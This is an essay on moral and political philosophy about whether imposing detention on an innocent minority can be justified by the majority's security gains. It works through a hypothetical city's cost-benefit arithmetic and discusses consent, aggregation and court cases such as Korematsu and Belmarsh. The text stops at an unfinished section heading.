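# Sacrificing a Minority for the Security of the Majority, and the Objection from Consent

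## What is in dispute

A government can sometimes make most of its people safer by placing a heavy burden on a few who have done nothing wrong and have not agreed to bear it. Philosophers disagree about when, if ever, it may do so. Some hold that a large enough total gain justifies the burden. Others hold that each of the few may refuse, and that without their agreement the size of the gain alone cannot justify it. The disagreement matters in practice because the same reasoning covers small burdens and very large ones. An essay in The New York Review of Books on trading liberty for security gives the example of passengers who take off their shoes at an airport checkpoint, a trivial loss of freedom. According to the essay, people have used the same logic to defend spying without warrants, mass detention, imprisonment without trial and abusive interrogation.

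### A city of one million

In a hypothetical city of 1,000,000 residents, the council is considering a security measure that would prevent 30 deaths. Each person saved would live another 40 years, so the measure would save 1,200 life-years. The police would have to detain 2,000 innocent residents for six months each, a total of 1,000 person-years of detention. If a year of detention is exactly as bad as a year of life lost, the measure produces a net gain of 200 years.

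| | Deaths prevented | Detention |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 30 | 2,000 |
| Effect on each | 40 years gained | half a year lost |
| Total | 1,200 years gained | 1,000 years lost |
| Average over all residents | about 10.5 hours gained | about 8.8 hours lost |

The surplus is sensitive both to how bad detention is compared with death and to the forecast of deaths. If a year in detention is more than 1.2 times as bad as a year of life lost, the measure does more harm than good. Many people would rather spend a year in a cell than lose a year of life, and if a year in detention is half as bad, the surplus grows to 700 years. But six months in detention can cost someone a job or a home, and those losses continue after release. If the measure prevents 25 deaths, gain and loss are equal, and if it prevents 24, it fails by its own standard.

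If the figures are right, though, the lives saved add an average of about 10.5 hours to each resident's expected life. Each detainee loses half a year, which is more than 400 times as much.

### The argument for the measure

The case in favour has three premises.

1. The gain from the measure (1,200 life-years) exceeds the loss (1,000 person-years).
2. Gains and losses that fall on different people can be summed to show which option is better.
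3. If an act produces a larger sum than the alternative, the act is permissible.

Therefore the city may detain the 2,000.

The argument is valid, so an opponent must reject at least one of its three premises. The premise that the gain exceeds the loss is partly factual, and supporters of security measures do not always establish it. *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* (Meisels 2005) reports that the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron demanded that those who wanted a "new balance" between liberty and security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 show that giving up a right would substantially increase people's security. Waldron did not think it was enough to want to calm an angry public or to be seen doing something.

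The next premise relies on *aggregation*, which means adding up gains and losses that fall on different people to judge which option is better. Its defenders start from the thought that a year of life matters equally whoever lives it. Its critics point out that nobody in the city enjoys 1,200 extra years, so the total is not a good for anyone. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains, if harms to different people never add up, then five deaths are no worse than one, and few of the philosophers who oppose sacrificing individuals accept that conclusion.

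Opponents can also agree that the measure leads to the better outcome and still deny that the council may bring it about. The encyclopedia's standard example is a surgeon who has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. Almost everyone condemns the surgeon who kills the healthy patient to save the other five. Some philosophers who judge acts by their results reply that we should assess general rules instead of single acts, and that a rule allowing such killings would have bad results. This reply may protect their view from the example, but they can then no longer claim that a greater total benefit in a particular case is enough to make an act permissible.

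### The objection from consent

The council proposes an *imposed sacrifice*, which is a serious burden put on people for the benefit of others, without their agreement and not as a penalty for wrongdoing. A convicted robber's prison sentence is not an imposed sacrifice, and neither is the risk that a volunteer accepts in a drug trial. The airport shoe check is not one either, because the burden is not serious.

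The objection to the measure also has three premises.

1. Each person has a right against being detained in this way.
2. Only that person's own consent, or liability, removes the right.
3. The 2,000 have not consented and are not liable.

Therefore the city may not detain them, even though the total gain is larger than the loss.

A person is *liable* to harm, in the sense used here, when they have lost their right against it through their own conduct. A man planting a bomb is liable to forcible restraint, but a neighbour who shares his surname is not. *Actual consent* is agreement that a competent, informed person has given freely and could have withheld, though philosophers disagree over when agreement meets those conditions. *Hypothetical consent* is agreement that a person would give under stated conditions but has not given. The objection concerns actual consent, so a supporter of the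 measure who says the detainees would have agreed under fair conditions is offering hypothetical consent as a substitute.

The right has several parts. The entry on rights in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) divided rights into privileges, claims, powers and immunities. In his terms, each resident has a claim against the city, which owes that resident a duty not to lock them up. Each resident also has a power to release the city from this duty by consenting, as boxers and skydivers do when they accept risks that others could not otherwise impose on them. *Notes on a utilitarian justification of rights* gives these examples and treats this control over another person's duty as what makes a right more than a duty under a different name. It limits the control, however, by holding that nobody can waive the right against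 being murdered. On the objection's account, each resident also has an immunity, which means that no one else, including a majority of the other residents, can release the city on that person's behalf.

The conclusion does not yet follow, because a right can remain in force and still be outweighed. A promise to meet a friend for lunch, for example, remains a promise when one breaks it to take an injured stranger to hospital. The objection therefore depends on a strong reading of its middle premise, on which a larger total can neither cancel nor override the right. A right this strong is a *constraint*, a moral bar on treating a person in a certain way even when doing so would bring more good overall.

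Constraints differ from goals, even the goal of protecting rights. *Nozick on Rights*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, describes a sheriff who could execute one innocent person to prevent a riot that would kill ten. The execution would seem to serve the goal of minimizing rights violations, but the sheriff may not carry it out if the innocent person's right is a constraint. Critics find this paradoxical, because someone who cares about rights would seem to have reason to prefer one violation to ten. A common reply is that each agent's duty is to avoid violating rights personally, so the sheriff cannot excuse a killing by pointing to the killings it prevents.

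Supporters of the city's measure can make the same point, since the 30 people who would die also have rights. According to Meisels, Waldron accepted that security might itself be an individual right whose protection could sometimes justify curtailing liberty, though he thought this required much stronger arguments than people were offering. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, report that some believers in constraints think a constraint can be overridden, especially when nothing else will avert a catastrophe. Thirty deaths are terrible, but the city would struggle to justify its measure on that ground with a surplus of only 200 years. A measure that prevented 30,000 deaths would be much harder to reject.

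### Ex ante and ex post

A policy can be judged *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or *ex post*, by what finally happens to each person. The same policy can look quite different under the two approaches.

The 10.5 hours is an ex ante figure. The measure lowers the average resident's risk of death by 30 in a million, and 30 millionths of 40 years is about 10.5 hours. No resident actually receives those hours. Ex post, 30 people, whom the city may never identify, live 40 years longer than they otherwise would have, 2,000 people have lost half a year, and the other 998,000 or so are as they would have been without the measure, apart from any relief from fear.

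How the police pick the detainees also affects residents' prospects before anyone is chosen. If the police draw lots among all the residents, everyone faces a 1 in 500 chance of six months in detention, an expected loss of about 8.8 hours, in exchange for 10.5 hours of expected life. Each resident has an expected net gain of roughly an hour and three quarters. If the police instead detain everyone in one neighbourhood, its 2,000 residents are certain to lose half a year, and the rest of the city gains its 10.5 hours without any risk of detention. The totals are the same either way, so the argument for the measure applies equally to both methods.

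A person's *complaint* against an option is their objection to it, measured by what they stand to lose. The choice of standpoint can even reverse which option faces the largest complaint. Ex ante, a resident of the chosen neighbourhood stands to lose half a year under the measure, while nobody stands to lose more than some hours without it. Ex post, the largest complaint belongs to someone who would die without the measure and lose 40 years.

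### Three senses of "minority"

People who object to sacrificing a minority may mean different things. In the plainest sense, a minority is the smaller number. The detainees are a minority of the city, at 0.2 per cent, but ex post they outnumber the people the measure saves, since 2,000 people are detained to save 30 lives. The phrase "the security of the majority" fits only the ex ante description, in which nearly everyone becomes very slightly safer.

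An *identifiable minority* is a smaller group whose members can be picked out in advance and know that the burden will fall on them. Detention by neighbourhood creates such a group, unlike the lottery. In a real counterpart that Waldron describes in *Safety and security*, an American who does not look like an Arab or dress like a Muslim can be fairly confident that counter-terrorism measures will fall on somebody else. Such a person can support harsh measures without the risk that the lottery would impose on every supporter.

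A group may also be a minority in the sense of being politically weak, without the votes or standing to stop a measure aimed at it. Meisels reports Waldron's observation that new limits on procedural rights in the United States, such as those governing arrests and wiretaps, already affected resident foreigners more than citizens. Foreigners cannot vote in federal elections. But political weakness does not always go with small numbers. Black South Africans were most of their country's population under apartheid but had no vote in its national elections, and the economist Mancur Olson argued that small, well-organised interests often get their way against a large public.

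These differences affect the two arguments in different ways. The number of detainees directly affects the total, while whether they are identifiable affects what each resident can expect. The detainees' political weakness is a reason to check the arithmetic, because the officials who estimate the deaths prevented and decide how bad detention is may not expect to be detained themselves.

### Utilitarianism, rights-based ethics and contractualism

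Most of the reasons on either side come from three families of moral theory. *Utilitarians* hold that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, which they identify with happiness, the satisfaction of desires or something similar. Standard utilitarians add up everyone's welfare and give no separate weight to how it is distributed. If there are no further effects to count, a utilitarian who judges acts individually and accepts the city's figures will conclude that the council should go ahead.

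In *rights-based ethics*, individuals have claims that limit what others may do to them for the sake of a better result. The best-known modern statement of this view is Robert Nozick's, that people "may not be sacrificed or used" for other ends unless they consent. Taylor quotes this line in *A Kantian Defense of Self-Ownership* when tracing the idea to Kant. Nozick's wording leaves open how much the right covers. One influential version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, forbids only using a person's body, labour or talents as a means.

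On that narrow version, the verdict on the city depends on why detention prevents deaths. If the police hold the attackers' relatives as hostages, they are using those relatives. If they lock up a whole neighbourhood because they cannot tell which resident is the attacker, the innocent detainees contribute nothing to saving the 30, who would survive just as well if those detainees had never existed. A philosopher who recognises only the right against being used could then approve the detention if its benefits outweighed its harms. The objection from consent therefore relies on a broader right not to be locked up without fault, whatever part the detention plays in the plan.

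*Contractualists* judge an act by principles that people would accept under fair conditions, or that nobody could reasonably reject. Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or conception of a good life. He argued that they would refuse a principle that might give some of them worse lives merely to increase the total benefit to others. He wrote that justice does not allow a larger sum of advantages to outweigh sacrifices imposed on a few, but conceded that he had probably put the point too strongly. He also allowed that an injustice is tolerable when it is necessary to avoid an even greater one. His principles apply primarily to a society's main institutions, so they do not directly settle whether a single police measure is just. John Harsanyi, also a contract theorist,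 argued instead that people choosing under such conditions would pick utilitarianism.

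## What a gain in security is, and who bears its cost

The city's table measures security in lives saved. Waldron calls this the "pure safety" conception, on which people become more secure as they become less likely to be killed or injured. He set it out in *Safety and Security*, a 2006 article in the Nebraska Law Review that he later adapted for a Cambridge University Press volume. He accepts physical safety as the core of security, but argues that security includes more. Each addition affects the argument for the measure because it changes the total, and some could count further against the detainees.

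### Ways of life, fear and assurance

A family that survives a bombing campaign by hiding in a sealed room is safe by the pure safety standard, but hardly secure. People want to go on working, raising children and making plans, and Waldron thinks they can reasonably ask a government to protect this way of life in the name of security, though not to guarantee that their plans succeed. They also want freedom from fear, because fear is a harm in itself as well as a response to danger. And they want assurance, since someone who spends a year expecting each day to be their last, and survives, was safe all along but could make no use of that safety. Waldron draws here on the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, who argued that expectation joins the separate moments of a life into a whole. *Moral Security*, a later philosophical paper, similarly argues against accounts that stop at survival, because people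 need some confidence that the basic structure of their lives will last.

These additions count against the measure as well as for it. Search warrants, defence lawyers and prompt hearings are also part of a way of life. In a 2007 essay for The New York Review of Books, Waldron recalled Churchill's remark that a knock on the door at five in the morning is probably just the milkman. If the police in the city draw lots, residents can no longer rely on that. The table includes the half a year lost by each person the police take, but it doesn't include any loss for residents who spend the year expecting the police to come.

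Waldron also objects in that essay to comparing terrorism with lightning or drowning in the bathtub. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 0.001 per cent of Americans, and three such attacks would have killed 0.003 per cent. By that standard, attacks could become more frequent than any society would tolerate and each person's risk would still look negligible. The council can use this argument to say that 30 deaths are not trivial in a city of a million. The detainees can use it too, since the harm to them is not trivial just because they are 0.2 per cent of the city.

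Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, denies that critics undermine the idea of a trade-off by making one value a component of the other. Defining security to include the secure enjoyment of liberty, for example, may seem to leave nothing to trade. Waldron largely agrees with Vermeule. He says that people who believe in the trade-off can restate it as one between the assurance of liberty and the assurance of safety, and that their opponents should not obstruct them with wordplay.

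Security does not justify unlimited sacrifices, even if no one can enjoy any right without it. Meisels, arguing from the classical idea of a social contract, gives security priority over liberty, holding that the two cannot be balanced because personal safety is a prerequisite of liberty. But as Waldron points out, it would be perverse to value security only for the sake of rights and then give up all the rights to get it.

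### When fear exceeds the danger

Including fear in the account of security creates a difficulty that Waldron raises himself. He imagines that many Americans in 2006 feared terrorism as much as would have been reasonable in Israel, where attacks were far more frequent. A government that ignores their fear because it is exaggerated seems condescending, since they still suffer from it. But he then asks us to suppose that nothing would calm them except jailing all the young Muslim men in their cities. Waldron expects defenders of civil liberties to object, and he asks whether it is clear what to think even if we consider only security.

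The answer makes a large difference in the city example. Suppose the detention calms the other 998,000 residents, and each values the calm as much as an extra hour of life. Their calm adds about 114 person-years to the surplus of 200. If each values it as much as nine extra hours, the calm alone outweighs the 1,000 person-years of detention. Locking up 2,000 innocent people would then count as a net gain even if it prevented no deaths.

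One could avoid this problem by defining security as pure safety and not counting fear. Waldron rejects this because he thinks nobody should define a concept in order to avoid hard questions. It would not fully work anyway, because fear can cause deaths, so even someone who counts only deaths has a reason to reduce exaggerated fear. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans than usual died on the roads in the year after the September 11 attacks because people drove instead of flying.

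Another response is to count everyone's fear, including that of the young men, their families and anyone who might be mistaken for them, as a utilitarian has to do anyway. This adds to the harm the measure is counted as doing, but it protects the minority only if their fear is intense enough to make up for their small numbers.

A better answer separates the benefit from the means of getting it. Relief from fear is a real benefit to the people who feel it, whether or not the fear is reasonable, and it can justify spending public money on patrols or better information. It does not follow that the government may take away other people's freedom to provide that relief. People fear the jailed men only because they are mistaken about them, and jailing the men would seem to confirm the mistake. This answer fits Waldron's earlier position that a need to pacify the public cannot justify curtailing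 liberty. But it depends on a limit to what the government may do to the men. Someone who judges the policy only by the sum of gains and losses needs another reason to leave out the majority's relief.

### Whose liberty and whose security

Waldron's main complaint in his 2003 article on the image of "balance" was about who loses liberty and who gains security. Meisels reports his warning that balancing "our" liberties against "our" security may really mean trading the liberties of a few for the security of the majority. Waldron expected restrictions after September 11 to fall mostly on a visible ethnic group. He also objected that reducing liberty gives the state more power, and that governments seldom use a power only for its intended purpose.

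A driver who chooses to wear a seat belt gives up a little freedom and becomes a little safer. Waldron's 2007 essay in The New York Review of Books contrasts this with an incident in which an airline removed Muslim men from a flight after they prayed before boarding and a passenger complained. The men lost their seats, and any gain in safety went to other people. Airport searches are more like the seat belt, since every passenger is searched and benefits from the searches.

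Waldron proposes replacing the single balance with a matrix that sets out whose liberty and whose security a policy changes. For the city, the matrix also needs an entry that the original table lacks, because detention can be dangerous. If one detainee in 400 died in custody, five people would lose about 40 years each and the surplus of 200 years would disappear. On that assumption, detention by neighbourhood would have these effects:

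| Change for each person | The 2,000 in the neighbourhood | The other 998,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | half a year lost | none lost |
| Risk of death in an attack | down 30 in a million | down 30 in a million |
| Risk of death in custody | up 2,500 in a million | unchanged |
| Fear of the police | up sharply | little changed |

The detainees lose security as well as liberty, even in the narrowest sense of security. Britain's counter-terrorism measures similarly made Jean Charles de Menezes radically less safe, as Waldron observes in the New York Review essay. Menezes was an innocent Brazilian electrician whom police officers hunting for terrorist suspects shot dead at Stockwell Underground station in London on 22 July 2005.

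The members of a nation may all benefit from belonging to a country that its enemies do not attack, but they do not all get the same protection. Poor people in Israel who had to travel by bus faced more danger from bombers than people with cars. Governments choose which threats to deal with first, and people who match the profile of a suspect may have reason to fear the police. Economists often describe security as a public good, meaning that nobody can be shut out of it and that one person's share does not reduce another's. Waldron calls this description "a bit of a cheat". If it were quite true, questions of distribution would hardly arise.

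Waldron adds that even an American whose looks put him beyond suspicion may lose something, because he has begun to think his safety depends on his ethnicity instead of his citizenship. This may be a loss for someone who values common citizenship, but the possibility of such a loss doesn't protect a minority from a majority that is content to think of itself in ethnic terms.

### Dworkin on fairness and necessity

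The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin developed the point about distribution in The New York Review of Books in February 2002. He argued that the choice would be easy if Americans only had to decide how much of their own freedom to exchange for safety, because almost none of them would ever face indefinite detention or a military tribunal. He thought the real question was what they owed to the foreigners who might.

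If detaining the 2,000 prevented even one death in the city, each resident outside the chosen neighbourhood would gain an average of about 21 minutes of expected life without giving anything up, so the detention would be in their interest. It would not be justified on an impartial sum, since it would gain 40 years and lose 1,000. Dworkin's first point therefore defeats balancing by a self-interested majority but not impartial aggregation.

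His argument against aggregation depends on his claim that comparing costs and benefits cannot settle what fairness requires. He supports this claim with an example from criminal procedure. Murderers are more dangerous than embezzlers, but courts do not give people accused of murder less protection, because an innocent person convicted of murder suffers at least as great an injustice as one convicted of embezzlement. A defender of aggregation could answer that the general rules of criminal trials have good results over time. That would explain the practice without appealing to fairness, so the practice alone is not enough to decide between the two views.

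Dworkin did not think rights were absolute. He accepted that an enormous threat, such as terrorists with nuclear weapons, could justify unfair measures if they substantially reduced the risk. But he insisted that a government taking such measures admit that they are unjust, because a government that thinks its treatment of suspects is fair has no reason to soften it. Having admitted the unfairness, the government should then show, as far as practicable, that the unfair treatment of each individual is necessary, and mitigate it where it can.

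Dworkin thought the American measures failed this test. The authorities jailed Ali al-Maqtari, a Muslim visitor, for eight weeks, apparently because his wife wore an Arab headdress, the couple spoke French, and they had box cutters, which both used at work. The council in the city would also fail the test if its only reason for detaining 2,000 people were that an attacker probably lived among them. The test is strict about how a government acts in an emergency, but it does not define how large a danger has to be before injustice becomes permissible.

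### Posner and Vermeule's reply

In *Terror in the Balance*, the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2007) defend the trade-off that Waldron and Dworkin attack. They argue that governments should have wide latitude in emergencies and may use whatever legal instruments ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. Their argument relies on a "security–liberty frontier". As Vermeule explains it, a government with a bad policy may be able to improve both security and liberty, but once it reaches the frontier, it can increase one only by reducing the other. It should then reduce liberty as long as the security gained is worth more, and restore liberty when the danger passes and liberty is again worth more.

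This picture is consistent with a common criticism of American policy after 2001. In a book that Waldron reviewed in 2007, the law professors David Cole and Jules Lobel argued that mass detention and abusive interrogation had made Americans both less free and less safe, partly by alienating the communities whose help the police needed. In Posner and Vermeule's terms, they were arguing that the policy was below the frontier. That would be a reason to change the policy, but it would not show that security and liberty never conflict.

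The frontier does not resolve the objection about distribution, because it plots total security against total liberty. Detention by lottery and detention by neighbourhood fall at the same point on it, so a government could reach the frontier and still not know which to choose.

The argument also assumes a "rational" and "well-functioning" government. Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), a discussion of the book, describes such a government as one that makes no systematic errors of judgement, seeks the welfare of the whole polity, and is as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as it was to restrict it. If the polity includes detainees, this government gives their losses full weight, and Dworkin's complaint about the selfish "we" does not apply. Waldron and Dworkin doubt that frightened majorities elect such governments.

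That doubt has a long history in American law. In a footnote to *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court suggested that judges might look more closely at laws aimed at "discrete and insular minorities", because ordinary politics may fail to protect them. Cole defends this role for judges in *Judging the Next Emergency* (2003), arguing that courts are insulated from everyday politics. In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* (2005), Posner and Vermeule reply that democracy is no more likely to fail in an emergency than at any other time, and that judges are less able to correct its failures during one. They also doubt that courts should give special protection to foreigners.

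Posner and Vermeule concede that minorities may lose in emergencies but add that minorities lose in normal times as well, according to *Democratic Failure and Emergencies*, a student article by James McDonald that answers them. This may be a good reason not to invent special rules for emergencies, but it offers little comfort to a minority that loses in both. The historical record is also mixed. Of the four American episodes Dworkin lists, only the internment of Japanese Americans was aimed at an ethnic group. The others were the suspension of basic rights in the Civil War, the punishment of people who criticised the draft in the First World War, and the Red Scare after the Second World War. These fell largely on people whose opinions or loyalties the government distrusted, who were often just as unpopular.

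### Korematsu

In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt authorised the army to exclude people from military areas. The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast and held most of them in camps. Roughly two-thirds of those removed were American citizens. Fred Korematsu, a 23-year-old citizen from Oakland, California, refused to go, and a court convicted him. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction six to three, a decision that Cole later called shameful.

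Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, agreed that restrictions on a single racial group are immediately suspect. But he accepted the army's judgement that it could not quickly separate the loyal from the disloyal, and added that war is "an aggregation of hardships" which all citizens feel to some degree. He was treating the removal as one group's share of a common burden. Japanese Americans, however, suffered the camps in addition to the ordinary hardships of war, including military service.

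Evidence available at the time suggested that the army could have acted differently. Justice Frank Murphy noted in dissent that British tribunals had examined about 74,000 German and Austrian nationals in six months and interned only about 2,000. In Hawaii, which Japan had attacked, people of Japanese ancestry made up more than a third of the population, and the authorities interned fewer than 2,000 of them. The islands' economy depended on the rest. On the West Coast, people of Japanese ancestry were a small share of the population, and few voters stood to lose from their removal.

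In the early 1980s a federal commission concluded that racial prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership had caused the internment of Japanese Americans. In 1983 a federal judge vacated Korematsu's conviction after researchers found that the government had withheld evidence contradicting the army's claims. Congress apologised in 1988 and provided $20,000 for each surviving internee. The Supreme Court repudiated its decision against Korematsu in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the same ruling that upheld a ban on entry to the United States by nationals of several mostly Muslim countries.

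Posner and Vermeule can say that the judges, whom the *Carolene Products* theory relies on to protect minorities, did not help, and that an honest cost-benefit analysis would have condemned the internment. But the dishonesty was in the estimate of the danger, and the officials and voters who accepted that estimate did not expect to go to the camps themselves. The case is strong evidence against trusting a majority's estimate of what it gains from burdening a minority, but weaker evidence against aggregation itself, because nobody has shown that the internment improved safety enough to test the principle.

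### Belmarsh

Sixty years later, British judges reached a different result. After September 11, Parliament allowed the Home Secretary to detain foreign nationals without trial if he suspected them of international terrorism and could not deport them, usually because they would face torture at home. He held most of them in Belmarsh prison in London. In December 2004, in *A and others v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the House of Lords ruled by eight to one that the scheme was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights.

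Most of the judges accepted that Britain faced an emergency, but they objected that Parliament had allowed the detention of foreigners and not of citizens. The government agreed that some British citizens posed the same kind of threat, and an official committee had reported that nearly half of the people under suspicion were British. Since the government dealt with those citizens without detaining them, it was hard to see why it needed to detain the foreigners. The foreigners were also free to leave for any country that would take them, which made little sense if they were too dangerous to be at large. Seven months after the ruling, four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Three of them were British-born citizens, to whom the detention power did not apply.

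The decision partly answers Posner and Vermeule's doubts about judges. A court may be unable to estimate well how many attacks a policy will prevent, since much of the evidence is secret. But it needs much less expertise to compare the treatment of two groups that the government itself describes as similarly dangerous. Judges can insist on an explanation for the difference in treatment without forecasting attacks themselves.

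Equality has limits as a protection, though. The ruling did not free the men, because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. The government could also have ended the discrimination by detaining British suspects. In 2005 Parliament replaced the scheme with "control orders", which were milder than prison and could confine a suspect of any nationality to one address for much of the day. Over six years the government imposed them on 52 people, and other people had little reason to notice.

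### Burdens on everyone

Lord Bingham, the senior judge in the Belmarsh case, quoted a passage that Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court wrote in *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949). New York City had banned advertisements on vehicles but let businesses advertise their own products on their own delivery trucks. The Railway Express Agency, which sold advertising space on its trucks, objected that its posters distracted drivers no more than anyone else's. The Court upheld the rule. Jackson agreed with the result because he thought the city could treat advertising for hire differently, but he wrote separately about equality. He argued that there was no better practical protection against arbitrary government than to require officials to impose on everyone the rules they would impose on a minority, because officials who can single out a few people escape the political punishment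 that would follow if they burdened many.

Jackson had dissented in *Korematsu*, but he did not oppose strong government. Later in 1949 he warned against turning the Bill of Rights into a "suicide pact", a phrase Dworkin quotes in setting out the case for harsher security measures. Jackson's point about generality is useful to people on both sides, because it lets a government impose heavy burdens if it is prepared to impose them widely.

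The city can apply Jackson's test. If the police spread the detention evenly, each resident would be confined for 8.8 hours, about the length of a night-time curfew. If one such curfew would prevent the same 30 deaths, the council could impose it on everybody, including its own members. Residents who thought that gaining 10.5 hours of expected life was not worth the curfew could vote the council out. If they put up with the curfew when they could easily have ended it, that is some evidence that they think it worthwhile. Support from 998,000 people for detaining the other 2,000 gives no such evidence.

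A security measure that burdens everyone can serve some of the purposes of consent, because the people who decide on it have a reason to weigh the burden, and each person who bears it gets something in return. But sharing a burden is not the same as consenting to it. A resident who votes against a curfew must still stay indoors, and a frightened majority may accept a harsh burden that a calmer one would refuse.

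A government also does not always have to make its rules general. Waldron attributes to Thomas Hobbes the view that a sovereign can work only through general laws, and so does his duty if he provides for the welfare of as many people as possible. Hobbes does not explain why the sovereign may not also act directly against particular people. Even if all laws were general, this would not show that a sovereign may neglect the people they serve badly.

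A rule can also apply to everyone in form but burden almost only one group. In 2010 France banned face coverings in public places, with exceptions for such things as motorcycle helmets and medical masks. The ban mainly burdened women who wore the full-face veil, about 1,900 of them by an official estimate. Most voters gave up nothing, so Jackson's political check did not operate. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights rejected the government's public-safety argument because France had not shown a general threat that would make a blanket ban proportionate. But it upheld the law as a way of protecting the conditions of "living together".

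Officials can also defeat a rule's generality by enforcing it selectively. In the 1880s San Francisco required anyone running a laundry in a wooden building to get permission, supposedly to prevent fires. The authorities refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved all but one of about 80 others. The Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), but the pattern was unusually clear. Selective enforcement is harder to prove when officers use their discretion case by case, or when screening software makes more mistakes about one group than another. Since 1976, American courts have also required anyone challenging a law's constitutionality on the basis of its unequal effect to show a discriminatory purpose as well.

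Uniform treatment can even make security less equal. Rosenthal, in *Policing and Equal Protection* (2003), argues that the constitutional promise of equal protection includes protection against crime. If the police patrol every district in the same way and wait for calls, people in poor and disproportionately minority areas remain in much more danger than people in rich ones, so making security equal may require policing districts differently. As a lawyer for the city of Chicago, Rosenthal had defended its ban on gang members loitering, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1999. He acknowledges that aggressive policing gives officers room to act on prejudice.

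His argument makes the most difference when the people who bear the burden are also the people in danger. Suppose that all 30 of the deaths in the city would occur in the neighbourhood where the police plan to detain everyone. The totals stay the same, but each of the 2,000 residents now spends half a year in detention and avoids a 1.5 per cent risk of death, worth 0.6 of a year. Each can therefore expect a net gain of about five weeks. The residents would now lose their liberty for their own safety rather than other people's, though the police would still lock up any resident who would rather take the risk.

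## The argument that the larger total justifies the sacrifice

Few people object to a burden that mainly protects those who bear it. But in most versions of the city's measure, the detainees bear the burden and other residents benefit, so its supporters have to explain why a gain to some people can justify a loss to others. They usually start by arguing that if every life matters equally, saving 30 people is better than saving 29, and a council that saw no difference would be treating the thirtieth person as if they did not count.

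### Caring about each person separately

Rawls and Nozick both accused utilitarians of forgetting that people are separate from one another. Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, makes the same accusation against opponents of aggregation. He distinguishes wanting two things to satisfy one desire from wanting each independently. Someone craving something sweet may want both fudge and chocolate, but lose interest in the chocolate after eating the fudge. Someone who wants a walk today and a dessert tomorrow wants each independently, so having one does not make the other less desirable. Chappell thinks we should care about other people in this second way. Anyone who cares about five strangers independently will want all five to live, and will find five deaths worse than one.

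He contrasts two imaginary people. Amy has a separate desire for each person's well-being. Jim has a single desire, that the worst-off person should be as well off as possible, so he stops caring about anyone's suffering as soon as he finds someone who is suffering more. Amy will sometimes accept a loss to one person to benefit others, but she regrets it for that person's sake. She does not treat people like banknotes, which one can swap for others of the same value without losing anything.

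The comparison is effective against Jim and anyone else who thinks two deaths are no worse than one, but most opponents of the detention do not think that. They can care about all the detainees and all 30 people who would die, and still ask how Amy should weigh her desires when she cannot satisfy them all. She will agree with the utilitarians only if the strength of each desire is proportional to the welfare at stake, so that 80 people losing half a year each matters exactly as much as one person losing 40 years. Caring about people separately does not require such proportionality. Someone who gave large losses more than proportional weight would also care about everyone, and would be even keener than a utilitarian to save the 30, because each of them would lose much more than a detainee.

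The argument is also about what people should want. Amy could prefer the outcome in which the 30 live and still believe that she has no right to lock anyone up to bring it about. Chappell thinks ethics is fundamentally about what people ought to want, so he would not give this belief much independent weight. Someone who believes in constraints rejects that starting point, and the contrast between Amy and Jim gives them little reason to change their mind.

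### From headaches to a death

Security measures often give each of a great many people a benefit much smaller than 40 years of life, such as less worry or a slightly lower risk. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that benefits like these can add up to enough to justify a death. He reasons in small steps to the conclusion that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent a large enough number of mild, hour-long headaches.

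1. Some harm short of death, perhaps a severe mutilation, is so bad that one death would be better than a large enough number of people suffering it.
2. One mutilation would in turn be better than a large enough number of some lesser harm, and so on down through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches.
3. Whenever one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is also better than the third.
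4. An act is permissible if no available alternative has a better outcome.

In one example of this argument, one death is less bad than a million broken legs, which are less bad than ten billion mild headaches. One death is therefore less bad than the headaches, and one may kill someone if that is the only way to prevent them.

Critics who think that no number of headaches can outweigh a death usually reject some step in the descent from one to the other. They say there is a harm along the way that no number of lesser harms can outweigh. Norcross thinks this break is hard to place at the top, because one would have to prefer the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe to a single death, and he finds a break further down even less plausible. But critics can also reject the argument without claiming that there is a break. Even if enough slightly lesser harms can always outweigh a given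 harm, it does not follow that a finite number of steps leads from death to a headache, because the steps could keep getting smaller and never reach one.

Others, notably the American philosopher Larry Temkin, reject the argument's third premise, a principle called *transitivity*, which links the small steps into a single comparison between a death and headaches. Norcross shows that, on this view, a trolley driver choosing between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches would find each option better than one of the others and worse than the remaining one, so whatever he did, he could have done something better.

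People who object to the city's measure on grounds of consent don't need to take a side in this dispute, because they already deny that a larger total is enough to make an act permissible. Norcross recognises this and addresses his argument to consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches a similar conclusion from attitudes to risk. He says it is better that one person die than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill about five of them. He also says it is better that they run this risk than that each of them suffer a moderate headache for 24 hours. It follows that one death is better than five million day-long headaches. Both judgements are attractive, but perhaps for incompatible reasons. The first is based on the final outcome, since about five people would otherwise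 die, while the second is based on each person's prospects, since a sensible person might accept so small a risk to avoid a day of pain. Someone who judged both choices by their final outcomes (ex post), and thought a headache trivial beside a death, would prefer five million headaches to five deaths.

### Speed limits and vaccines

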